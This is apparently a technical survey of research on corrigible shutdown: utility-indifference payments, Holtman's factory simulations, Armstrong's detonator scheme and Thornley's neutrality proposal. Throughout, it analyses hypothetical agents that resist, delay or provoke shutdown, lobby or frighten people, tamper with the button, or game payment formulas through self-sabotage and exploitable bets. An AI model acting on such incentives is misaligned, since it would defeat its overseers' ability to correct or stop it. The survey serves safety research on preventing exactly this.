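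With $w$ at 10%, the safe software scores 0.9 × 9.99 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.29 and the dangerous software 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. The agent writes the safe version, and would do so even if that lowered $U_N$ by up to about 111 units. In the coin example, the agent scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 with or without the arm, so the fix for managing the news still works.

Arbital's agent also used fixed weights, but it still treated its button as an outcome pump because $U_N$ did not count when the button was pressed. In the commenters' formula, $U_N$ counts in every case, so committing to press the button if an asteroid strikes would not make the strike any less bad for the agent.

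The formula does not determine how much to sacrifice for safety. One of the paper's authors replied that the choice of $w$ is redundant, because doubling the weight on $U_S$ has the same effect as doubling $U_S$ itself. The scale of $U_S$, which the conditional payment had made irrelevant, therefore matters again. A bad choice is less dangerous here than it was with the fixed reward, because it makes the agent prepare too little or too much for shutdown rather than giving it a reason to fight over the button.

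There may be no single value of $w$ that suits every decision. The commenter who proposed the formula imagined an agent that decides it must take over the world to save it, and that building obedience into its army of subagents isn't worth the risk of failure. If skipping that step gained the agent a million units of $U_N$, then with $w$ at 10% only a penalty of more than nine million units of $U_S$ would stop it. Raising the weight on $U_S$ enough to deter this could make the agent fuss endlessly over small jobs. He thought a well-designed $U_S$ would punish large failures more heavily than small ones. That is probably right, but the approach then depends on a function that nobody knows how to write.

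Some compromise of this kind looks unavoidable. Soares and colleagues note that an agent cannot act exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$ before a press and also give up $U_N$ to keep itself able to shut down. Designers also cannot tell it to preserve that ability above all else, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. The fixed probability at least makes the designer specify how much $U_N$ the agent should give up to preserve that ability.

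### When the press itself changes what the agent can achieve

In the coin example, a press affects $U_N$ only by shutting the agent down. Real presses might affect it in other ways. Suppose that, in the factory example, pressing the button also sets off an alarm that halts the line for an hour, so the best $U_N$ attainable after a press is 1 lower than without one. The agent can give up 0.1 units of utility to obstruct the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%.

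| Morning's action | $U_N$ if no press | Best $U_N$ after a press | Score, observation-based payment | Score, conditional payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | **10** |
| Obstruct the programmers | 9.9 | 8.9 | **9.8** | 9.9 |

Karl's agent obstructs, because its payment compensates it for shutting down but not for the hour lost to the alarm. The indifferent agent keeps working. If a button press increased what the agent could achieve, Karl's agent would have a reason to cause one. A payment defined by intervention is an attempt to separate these effects, and is based on what the agent would have got if only the button's state had been different.

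Karl's agent obstructs here even though working is better whether or not somebody presses. This breaks the weak indifference condition from the proof about the sealed bets, whereas the indifferent agent broke the sane pure bets condition when it paid for an arm. The proof shows that no agent can satisfy both conditions in every case, so a payment that stopped the agent from buying arms was bound to go wrong in some other case.

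Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a further gap, which arises before anyone can press the shutdown button. He studied how programmers' mistakes affect agents that learn what a human wants from the human's recommendations. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the agent treat the −50 as a large gain. If the faulty agent takes the risky route, it passes through a "button state", where the human can order it to shut down and its code forces it to obey.

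Carey's agent receives a payment for shutting down equal to what it expected to earn once it had reached the button state. This is fair compensation for an agent already there, but it ignores what the agent could have earned by going another way. If a detour around the button state would leave the faulty agent slightly worse off, it goes through the button state and shuts down when told to. The human's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the detour would leave the agent slightly better off, it takes the detour and nobody can stop it. One time in twenty, the agent is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, no instructions from the human could make the expected payoff positive.

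Carey suggests that an agent might make such a gain by finding another use for the physical or computing resources that go into the button. A commenter in the 2014 discussion gave the example of programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm. An agent that makes paperclips might take this arm apart for the metal, without intending to avoid shutdown. The conditional payment would not prevent this either, because the extra paperclips also raise the average $U_N$ over the unpressed cases.

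One could instead set the payment equal to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. Carey replies that an agent kept exactly indifferent will often have no preferred action. Telling it to break ties by deferring to the human would not help much. Its options would be tied whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown, so it would defer almost constantly, and there would be little point in making it autonomous. He leaves the problem unsolved.

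### Holtman's car factory

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) built on Armstrong's work and arrived at what amounts to Karl's payment for an agent that acts many times. Holtman tested it in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 timesteps. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns it a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can build one car fewer and use the effort to lobby them to press earlier or later.

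The agent predicts its world perfectly and discounts each later step by a further 10%. Its rewards work as follows:

1. Until somebody presses, it collects its normal reward.
2. At the first step after a press, it collects the post-press reward plus a one-off payment of $V_N - V_S$. Here $V_N$ is the total discounted reward it could expect from that state onwards by pursuing the normal goal, and $V_S$ is the same for the post-press goal.
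3. After that, it collects only the post-press reward.

When people press after step 6, 19 steps are left. With Holtman's rewards, $V_N$ is about 173 and $V_S$ about 86.5, so the agent receives the difference, about 86.5, as a payment. This brings its prospects after the press back to about 173, as if it could have gone on building petrol cars.

Without the payment, the simulated agent lobbies people to delay pressing the button, and if its lobbying is effective enough, they never press it. Holtman also tried raising the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent still lobbies for a delay when the reward is 1.5, lobbies for an earlier press when it is 2.5, and refrains from lobbying only when it is exactly 2. With the payment, the agent does not lobby at any level of influence he reports, and people press the button at the end of step 6.

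He compared two alternatives based on the 2015 formula. The first, the conditional payment, is often undefined in this factory because the agent knows for certain when a press is coming. His simulator used zero in those cases, and the agent lobbied. The second dropped the condition but still calculated the payment from one step before the press. This counted the last nine petrol cars at 2 each under one goal and −2 each under the other, which produced a spurious bonus of 36. An agent with strong lobbying power then tried to bring the press forward to collect the bonus sooner. Starting the calculation from the state after the press avoids both faults.

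The simulations also illustrate Theorem 6. In one run, the agent spends step 6 improving a petrol line that it will never use, although it knows the button is about to be pressed. In another, something will disable electric production at step 10. The agent could prevent this by building one car fewer at step 3, but it doesn't, and it produces nothing after step 10.

To address this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 at any step where the best attainable $V_S$ falls below a small threshold. The penalty also applies in the imagined future from which the agent calculates $V_N$, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer an early or a late press. With the penalty, the agent gives up the car and protects electric production. If it can build a second petrol line with or without a stop function at the same price, the penalty also makes it choose the one with the stop function.

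Holtman's agent will give up a great deal to reach the threshold but nothing to go beyond it, whereas an agent with the commenters' fixed probability always places some value on a better shutdown. Holtman's design also protects only against problems that the post-press reward measures. That reward counts finished cars, so if a subagent makes only petrol engines, the agent has no reason to ensure that anyone can stop the subagent. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their subagents anyway, since they may later want them for other jobs, but he doesn't prove this.

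In the 2015 model, the agent's utility function lies outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman puts it inside the world, so the agent can rewrite its own goals. He proves that, if a button press is possible, his agent has a reason to preserve even the goal it would follow after the press. The payment subtracts the most that an agent pursuing that goal could achieve. An agent that had rewritten the goal would act differently after a press and achieve less than this maximum, and the payment would not make up the difference. The payment therefore compensates the agent when it is unable to shut down well, but not when it could shut down well and fails to.

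The agent may give up this protection if offered enough reward. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its payment rule, and six cars are enough. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the number of cars needed to 5,006.

The agent can also raise its payment by building a device that sabotages electric production as soon as it detects an agent whose only goal is the post-press one. The real agent never sets this device off, because its own reward function still contains both goals and the payment rule. But $V_S$ is calculated for a hypothetical agent with only the post-press goal, which would trigger the sabotage. This lowers $V_S$ and raises the payment, so the agent starts lobbying for an early press. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. Like the coin-reading arm, the device changes a number in the payment formula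 without improving anything the designer cares about. Holtman removes the incentive by calculating both values with the agent's full reward function, so that the device has nothing to detect.

Holtman concludes that his agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements, and a sixth about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown. His formal proofs cover the first and the fifth, showing that the agent follows its normal goal, with the added penalty, before the button is pressed and the post-press goal afterward. For these proofs, he assumes that nothing in the agent's world can force it to lose its reward function. For the requirements about the button, he relies on making the agent worse off if it tampers with the button. He acknowledges that an agent that meets all six requirements may still lobby people for other reasons.

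A simulation in which the agent can press or disable the button at step 3 shows most clearly why tampering must leave the agent worse off. If doing either reduces that step's output by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. If output stays the same, it is indifferent, and if output rises by 1%, it tampers. The margin between safe and unsafe behaviour is as narrow as in Carey's detour. Holtman suggests a button that counts as pressed whenever a remote centre stops sending signed messages of permission, so that disabling it would mean stealing a well-guarded key. That should deter an agent with no particular reason to tamper, but it cannot deter one that would gain more by disabling the button than it would lose by stealing the key.

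### The coin test in the factory

Holtman simulated a version of the coin and the arm. At step 3, the agent can build a small arm without giving anything up, and then gamble that step's production. If it wins, it makes 20 cars instead of the usual 10. If it loses, it makes none, and the arm presses the button.

| Chance of winning | No payment | Conditional payment | Holtman's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
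| 30% | declines | gambles | declines |
| 50% | declines | gambles | indifferent |
| 60% | declines | gambles | gambles |
| 70% | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The agent without a payment gambles only at better than fair odds, because losing also leads to a button press, which ends its petrol production. The agent with the conditional payment gambles at every chance of winning that Holtman tried. Holtman's own agent considers only the odds and ignores the arm, as it should under Karl's formula.

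Even so, Holtman counts its behaviour at 50% and above as a failure of the third requirement, since the agent takes an action that may cause a press. This is partly because his test lets the agent gamble only by building the arm that presses the button. He argues that if the agent could take the same bet without the arm, and the arm used up significant resources, it would not build one. That follows from his definitions, but he did not simulate it.

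He also did not run the original case, in which the coin is tossed anyway and the agent decides only whether to build the arm, but his definitions settle that case too. When the arm presses the button after a loss, the payment makes up for what the agent could have earned from then on, but not for the cars it has just failed to build. The arm leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged, so the agent won't build it if that means making even one fewer car. If the arm were useful enough for something else, such as tightening bolts, the agent would build it and would have no reason to disconnect it from the button.

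## Defining the payment by an intervention, and the bets that exploit it

Karl's payment stops the agent from buying arms, but it gives the agent a reason to obstruct people when a button press would itself lower normal utility, as the factory alarm does. Soares and colleagues had instead suggested reasoning about what would have happened if nobody had touched the button. In the 2014 discussion, one of them turned this idea into a formula, and a commenter soon found a bet that exploits it.

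### Reading the button and setting it

A low barometer reading is a reason to expect rain, but not if somebody caused it by pushing the needle down with a finger. The condition "no press" in the conditional payment works like reading the barometer. An intervention works like pushing the needle, because it sets the button to unpressed from outside, overrides whatever would normally have determined its state, and changes only what follows from the button being unpressed. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is do(no press).

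With the arm in place, an agent that reads the button as unpressed can infer heads. If something outside the system holds the button up, the arm pushes in vain after tails, and the button stays unpressed whichever way the coin lands:

$$p(\text{heads} \mid \text{no press}; \text{arm}) = 1 \qquad p(\text{heads} \mid do(\text{no press}); \text{arm}) = 0.5$$

The normal utility expected under the intervention is therefore 5 with the arm and 5 without it.

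### A payment taken from the other case

The proposed formula gives the agent, in each case, what it achieves there plus what it could have expected if an intervention had put the button in the other state:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) + E[U_S \mid do(\text{press}); a_1] & \text{if } o \text{ shows no press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press}); a_1] & \text{if } o \text{ shows a press} \end{cases}$$

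The added terms are the interventional payment. Nothing in the formula cancels $U_S$, so the agent has a reason to write software that lets its machines halt safely. The formula's author thought it seemed to meet all five requirements but was not confident, because the team had taken a while to notice the problem of managing the news in their first version.

Nobody in the discussion applied the formula to the coin example. The calculation below applies it, with shutdown worth 3 as before, and shows that the arm still ends up better off.

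| First action | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, nobody presses | 10 + 3 = 13 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 8 |
| Build the arm | 10 + 3 = 13 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 10.5 |

If presses come at random times, watching still scores 8, because each press is worth 3 + 5. The arm can no longer raise the payment, but it still controls when the agent receives it. The payment values the unpressed case at 5, the average over both results of the toss. After tails that case is worth 0, so a press then gains the agent 5. The agent would give up as much as 2.5 units of normal utility for the arm, half of what it would give up under the conditional payment. It would give up the same amount to remove an arm that presses after heads.

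The wild gambles mostly disappear. Suppose the agent can take a certain 50 or bet on a prize of 100, with an arm that presses after every loss. If the chance of winning is $w$, a loss brings in the expected value of the bet, $100w$, so the bet scores

$$100w + (1-w)\,100w = 100w\,(2-w)$$

apart from the constant 3. At one in a thousand this is about 0.2, and the agent takes the certain 50. It prefers the bet once $w$ exceeds about 29%, whereas a plain maximiser of $U_N$ would wait for 50%.

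To remove the remaining incentive, the payment must depend on how the coin landed. The designer can have it calculated by first inferring from the observation how the coin landed, then changing only the button and working out what would have followed. After tails, the unpressed case is then worth 0, and the arm scores 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 3 = 8, the same as watching. The calculation also handles the factory alarm, because it keeps the coin fixed, which a press does not affect, but removes the alarm, which a press causes. Working then scores 10 and obstructing 9.9, leaving out a constant common to both, so the agent works.

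*Stop button*, a later proposal, intervenes one step further back, on whether a human tries to press the button. It defines two values for each quantity, one for when a human tries and one for when nobody does. A commenter on *Stop button* considers an agent whose prospects have just worsened. Shutdown now looks attractive, so the agent thinks about frightening people into wanting it. This would gain the agent nothing, because the proposal stipulates the hypothetical attempt regardless of what people actually want.

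Defining the payment by an intervention also makes the agent ignore warnings. Suppose a coin landing heads means that people are about to press the button. The agent sees heads and can make either a paperclip, worth 1 if they press it, or a staple, worth 1 if they don't. Under the interventional payment, the paperclip scores 1 + 0 and the staple 0 + 1, so they tie. The agent would therefore make the staple if that saved a hundredth of a unit, even though it knows that only the paperclip will be useful.

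### A bet on whether the press counts

The commenter's bet is simpler than the coin. Somebody is certain to press the button, nothing the agent does afterwards matters, and $U_N$ is otherwise 0. The agent can give up 1 unit of $U_N$ now to receive 2 if the coming observation does not count as a press. The observation will count as a press, so the agent should refuse the bet.

Whether the agent accepts the deal depends on what the intervention changes. The 2015 model lists the observations that count as presses. On one reading, do(no press) leaves the agent's observation as it is but removes it from the list. If the deal pays out only when the agent observes something else, this change doesn't trigger the payout, so the agent computes −1 for accepting and refuses. But if the deal pays out when the observation is not on the list, the agent computes −1 + 2 = +1 for accepting and 0 for refusing,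 so it accepts. The press then occurs, and the agent loses one unit without receiving the payout.

The formula's author replied by splitting the observation into two parts. $P$ records only whether the button counts as pressed, and $R$ contains everything else the agent observes, including the sight of people pressing it. The intervention changes $P$ and leaves people's behaviour alone:

$$U(a_1, (p, r), a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, (p, r), a_2) + E[U_S \mid do(P = \text{press}); a_1] & \text{if } p = \text{no press} \\ U_S(a_1, (p, r), a_2) + E[U_N \mid do(P = \text{no press}); a_1] & \text{if } p = \text{press} \end{cases}$$

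This makes the agent refuse a deal that pays 2 if people leave the button alone. In the imagined case, people still push the button but $P$ somehow fails to register the push, so the agent expects no payout and computes −1. But if the deal pays 2 when $P$ itself reads "no press", the agent again computes +1 and accepts. It values a world in which people press the button and $P$ stays unpressed anyway, so anyone can exploit it by promising great things in that world.

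The author conceded the point. The obvious further fix is to stop $P$ from affecting anything else, for example by having the agent act as if nobody offering a bet could observe $P$. He thought this would be very hard to set up, and an ugly patch even if it worked. $P$ exists to shut the agent down, so anyone who can see whether the machine has stopped can settle a bet on $P$. The commenter considered a rule against deals that exist only because of some feature of the agent's algorithm, but found it too rigid. He wondered about a probabilistic version, which nobody worked out.

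The stake of 1 is arbitrary, because the agent will accept any such deal if the promised return exceeds the stake, and it will accept a hundred in a row. The next table compares the payments on three tests. The third test uses a 99% chance of a press so that the conditional payment is defined.

| Test | Conditional | Observation-based | Interventional | Interventional, coin held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
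| Most it gives up for the arm | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Obstructs because of the alarm | no | yes | no | no |
| Accepts the bet on $P$ | yes | no | yes | yes |

The last design passes two tests but fails the bet. The proof about the courier and the two countries gives a reason to expect some failure like this, because it shows that an agent that won't give anything up to influence the button must choose wrongly on some bets.

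### Armstrong's detonator

In 2010, Armstrong had approached the problem using a real event, whereas the formula above uses an imaginary one. His story has an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, a room full of explosives, and a person ready to detonate them at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that wants to defect must first take control of the explosives or the person, which would add only a little difficulty for a very intelligent AI. If the AI were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably defect without taking control of either, since the simpler plan is less likely to fail, and people could then destroy it.

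The designer could get this indifference by setting the utility of destruction equal to that of a successful defection, but a designer who knew the utility of defection could just lower it. Armstrong wanted a method that works on a utility function too complicated for people to understand.

He puts a chance event, $X$, between the detonator and the explosives. They go off if $X = 1$, which is almost certain, and fail to go off if $X = 0$. He then sorts the worlds in which $X$ takes place into groups with the same history up to that moment. Within each group, $E_1$ contains the worlds where $X = 1$ and $E_0$ those where $X = 0$, and $\bar{u}(S)$ is the average of the original utility $u$ over a set of worlds $S$. The new utility of a world $\omega$ is

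$$v(\omega) = \begin{cases} u(\omega) - \bar{u}(E_1) + \bar{u}(E_0) & \text{if } \omega \text{ is in } E_1 \\ u(\omega) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average of $v$ over $E_1$ is then $\bar{u}(E_1) - \bar{u}(E_1) + \bar{u}(E_0) = \bar{u}(E_0)$, the same as the average of $v$ over $E_0$. Until $X$ happens, the AI's decisions do not depend on how likely $X = 1$ is.

The scheme passes the coin test. Suppose an arm presses the button after tails, and the signal then has to get past $X$. $X$ occurs only in worlds where the coin has already landed tails, so the correction compares shutdown with failed shutdown, both after tails. $U_N$ assigns 0 to both, and the arm scores 5.

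A reader of the scheme thought that an agent could get round it by observing nothing until the end. The agent arranges for a helper to play a lottery, try to destroy the agent if the ticket loses, and hand over the winnings otherwise. Armstrong answered that the helper can only trigger the detonator, and by then the ticket has lost, whether or not the explosives work. He groups worlds by what has happened in them, so what the agent has seen makes no difference. He also proves that the same equality holds for coarser groups, because $X$ is independent of everything before it. People with a rough version of the utility function can use this result to check that the correction is still in force.

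Armstrong was less sure that the correction would survive self-improvement. He expected an AI with a corrected utility function to adopt only successors that are also corrected. But it might have a reason not to, for example if another agent swore to blow up every AI built this way. It might also raise the value of defecting in worlds where $X$ never happens.

*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an early forum post on the method, gives a further reason not to plant a false belief about $X$ instead. A developing superintelligence might discover that people had tampered with its beliefs, conclude that the tampering had made it less effective, and restore the original ones.

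### A fortune staked on a blocked signal

Benja Fallenstein, one of the authors of the 2015 paper, rewrote Armstrong's scheme in that paper's model to see whether the fault carried over. Let $s = 1$ if people give the shutdown command and $x = 1$ if the signal gets through. The agent switches to $U_S$ only if both equal 1, and in that case it receives

$$U_S - E[U_S \mid s=1, x=1; a_1] + E[U_N \mid s=1, x=0; a_1]$$

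In every other case it receives $U_N$. Averaging as before gives

$$E[U \mid s=0; a_1] = E[U_N \mid s=0; a_1] \qquad E[U \mid s=1; a_1] = E[U_N \mid s=1, x=0; a_1]$$

The agent gives a shutdown command its true probability, but plans as if the signal will fail once the command is given. In effect, it assigns successful shutdown zero probability and scales up the tiny probability of a blocked signal to make up the difference.

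If the agent can influence $x$, it can use the old trick again. It makes sure that somebody gives the command, and builds a device that blocks the signal only if its lottery ticket wins. The ticket then wins in every case where the signal is blocked, so the agent values it as a certain win. Fallenstein called this an infinite improbability drive, and could find no way to build one if $x$ is independent of everything else.

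Even so, the agent takes terrible bets. Suppose the chance of a blocked signal is 1 in $10^{100}$. The agent tells a businessperson that it will have its own button pressed and proposes a wager. If the signal gets through, it will hand over everything it owns. If the signal fails, the businessperson will hand over ten times as much. Counting the agent's assets as 1 unit, the wager is really worth

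$$-1 \times (1 - 10^{-100}) + 10 \times 10^{-100} \approx -1$$

Once somebody has given the command, the agent plans only for the case where the signal is blocked, so it values the bet at +10. It accepts, loses everything and shuts down.

Without the command, the agent would see the wager as almost certain ruin and decline, so the offer gives it a reason to get its own button pressed. This breaks the third of the five requirements. Building the arm is a different fault, because there the agent gains by making the button depend on news about something else, rather than by making something else depend on the signal. Fallenstein also tried a version that avoids conditioning on a command that might have probability zero, but an agent using it accepts the same wager.

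### A random event that nobody can influence

In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) generalized the use of a random event. The designer picks an event that the AI cannot manipulate, such as a well-defined chaotic process or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past one, and makes what people care about depend on it. For the button, the agent's goal changes only if somebody presses it and $X = 1$, and the counterfactual is $X = 0$. The agent can neither influence the event's causes nor learn about them in advance, so learning that $X = 0$ is equivalent to setting $X$ to 0 from outside, and the agent needs no imaginary variable outside physics.

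"Cannot influence" has to mean more than that the overall probability stays fixed. Armstrong shows why in his paper on agents that learn their values, using an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It will soon learn which is easier, and can produce three units of the easier one or one of the harder. If it never settles the moral question, it will do the easier one and expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If asking would bring the answer that the harder one is right, it would then produce one unit of that and get 1, so it avoids asking. Yet asking leaves the overall probability of each moral view at one half. Armstrong therefore requires that no action change these probabilities given any fact. The arm exploits the same gap, since it can leave the overall chance of a press at 50% while raising the chance after tails to 100%.

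In the comments on the recipe, Nate Soares objected that it amounts to causal decision theory. If $X = 0$ means that the predictor in Newcomb's problem may be wrong, an agent that plans for $X = 0$ takes both boxes. Armstrong replied that he meant the recipe for outside events that could have gone differently, such as a button press, not for the agent's own choice.

Paul Christiano's objections are harder to answer. An agent that plans for an extremely unlikely event may start to believe strange things, because far-fetched hypotheses become relatively plausible once the ordinary explanations are nearly impossible. This limits how rare $X = 0$ can safely be. The agent's behaviour also depends heavily on what people do when a button that works 99.9999% of the time fails. Christiano expected them to panic and turn the machine off some other way.

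The factory agent example shows the effect of panic. As before, working is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of a press, while obstructing people, perhaps by calming their fears, is worth 9 and has a 10% chance of a press. Suppose people blow up the factory if they find that the button doesn't work, which makes $U_N$ 0.

| Morning's action | People accept a failed button | People blow up the factory |
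|---|---|---|
| Work | **10** | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Obstruct the programmers | 9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = **8.1** |

Explosions almost never happen, since the button almost always works. But the agent plans as if the button will fail whenever people try to use it, so it treats every attempt as leading to a bombing and has a reason to prevent attempts. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic. It attributes the problem to the agent ignoring most of the actual probability, which gives it odd beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. The criticism applies both to interventions and to rare events used in their place.

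Christiano thought it natural to plan for events that are reasonably likely. If the button failed one time in ten, people would be used to this and might not panic. But they would also have to accept an agent that keeps running one time in ten when they want it off.

### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke sorted these methods by their purpose. A designer may want a reward that depends on an event the agent has no reason to manipulate, an agent that acts as if some event could never happen, or a smooth change from one reward to another. Armstrong and O'Rourke's central concept is an unriggable event, whose probability after any possible history doesn't depend on what the agent does from then on.

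The running example is a robot at a concert. Half the visitors are old enough to drink, and each looks the right age two times in three. At the door, the robot gives a visitor a wristband, refuses one, or asks for ID, which lowers its reward by 1. Humans check 1% of its decisions, correct any mistake and deduct 1. At the bar, it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one.

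If the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, it can expect 1/2 − 1/300, or about 0.50, per visitor. If it gives them to everyone, it can expect 0.99, so it gives everyone a wristband.

*The policy counterfactual* replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID". That depends only on the visitor's age, so the robot cannot rig the condition and serves only people it believes to be adults. However, the real wristband no longer controls the drinks. Similarly, an agent with a shutdown button would obey the presses people would have made under some default policy, and a real press would do nothing by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is no use to people who want actual control.

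*The causal counterfactual* restores that control by attaching reward to a drink only if a human has checked the visitor's ID. The reward is positive if the ID was valid and negative if not. The robot can't affect the checks or anyone's age. Suppose the robot has given a wristband to someone who looks adult, and it has heard nothing since. The chance that a human has checked this person and found an adult is 2/299. If a check had found a minor, the robot would have noticed the resulting correction and penalty. The expected reward for serving is therefore 2/299, which is tiny but enough to make the robot serve. If the visitor has no wristband, no human can have found a valid ID, so serving could only lose reward.

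The rare checks in Armstrong's random-event method serve the same purpose as $X = 0$. The formal definition also requires the reward for each case to be independent of the event that selects it. The businessperson's wager breaks this condition by tying the agent's fortune to the signal, and the bet on $P$ breaks it by tying that fortune to the button variable. The method therefore assumes that no such bets are available, rather than teaching the agent to refuse them.

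With *effective disbelief*, the robot's reward is constant when humans don't check a visitor, so it acts as though they check every one. The 2010 scheme similarly makes the agent disregard a successful detonation, and its wager is the visible result. The conditional payment doesn't belong to this class of schemes, because an agent able to build an arm can also rig a button press.

*Seamless transition* is the closest match for Karl's payment and Holtman's. When the goal changes, the agent receives what it could still have earned under the old reward, minus what it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the agent would then neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. To make the correction more stable, they suggest subtracting only a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of what the agent expects under the new reward. In their example, giving a wristband to someone who looks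 too young raises the expected penalty at the door by 1/300 and the expected reward at the bar by 297/300. So $\varepsilon$ can be at most 1/297, or about a third of one percent, before the robot goes back to giving wristbands to everyone.

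## Agents that are neutral about when they are shut down

The earlier designs rely on compensating the agent by exactly the right amount. Elliott Thornley's proposal needs no compensation. His agent has no preference about how long it runs, and would still have none if one of its possible futures became much better or worse.

The proposal grew out of a negative result. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when this is costly. Thorstad restates the first theorem. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

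1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
4. It doesn't mind swapping one possible result for another that it considers equally good.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
6. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

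This agent reliably prevents a button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

The agent leaves the button alone only if the two prospects tie. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that ordinary ties are fragile because the agent's preferences are assumed to be complete, which roughly means that any improvement to one of two tied options breaks the tie. He therefore proposes training agents with incomplete preferences.

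### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

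People have preferences like these too, though they can look incoherent. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No set of scores for the three flavours can reproduce these choices. This person would choose pistachio if the mint were bad enough, but an agent that satisfies POST and likes paperclips would choose at random even between a short life with no paperclips and a long life with a billion.

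Philosophers have worried that an agent with incomplete preferences could accept a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. It might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice.

### From random choice to Neutrality

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths of time before shutdown would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a capable agent never faces a choice between options whose lengths are certain. It is always at least slightly unsure when shutdown will come, so each of its options is a lottery that gives every length at least a small probability. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise that probability, whatever evidence it saw,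 and would accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length came up and won nothing otherwise.

He then adds the condition that an agent with no preference between the possible results of a lottery won't sacrifice anything to make some of them more likely. For example, someone who is happy with any flavour on a prize wheel won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin. This condition and POST, once POST is extended from trajectories to lotteries, together imply Neutrality, meaning that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

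The exact version applies when two options each give some chance to the same lengths. If one option is at least as good as the other given each of those lengths, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses the better option.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first timestep but is much more likely to be able to make paperclips at a second.

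| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown at timestep 2 | 90%, makes 1 | 10%, makes 0 |
| Shutdown at timestep 3 | 10%, makes 3 | 90%, makes 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | **1.8** |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent ignores the percentages and compares the options one row at a time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in each row, so the neutral agent allows it.

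The agent allows shutdown here because resisting would use up something it values. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, since time, energy and computing power spent on resistance can't also go directly into paperclips. One exception is that a neutral agent could block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site, so he suggests giving people several independent ways to shut it down. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend a cent to keep the button working, because it won't give up resources to change when it is shut down.

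### Neutrality+ and long-term plans

Neutrality alone often doesn't determine what the agent does. Suppose an agent can earn its user either $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first plan is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so neither is at least as good as the other in both cases.

To fill the gap, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let $X_l$ be what option $X$ offers given that the trajectory has length $l$, and let $u_l$ be the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. An expected-utility maximiser and a neutral+ agent then rank options by

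$$\text{expected utility: } \sum_l p(l \mid X)\,u_l(X_l) \qquad\qquad \text{Neutrality+: } \sum_l u_l(X_l)$$

The neutral+ agent leaves out $p(l \mid X)$, the chance of each length under option $X$. In the money example, the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The designer still has to decide how much a dollar counts in a short life compared with a long one. Thornley would train the agent to be indifferent between particular mixed lotteries, which fixes this ratio. The designer can choose the ratio to make the agent act as if each length had any given fixed probability. The agent's estimates of when it will shut down can still be accurate, but it behaves like a person who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any given moment.

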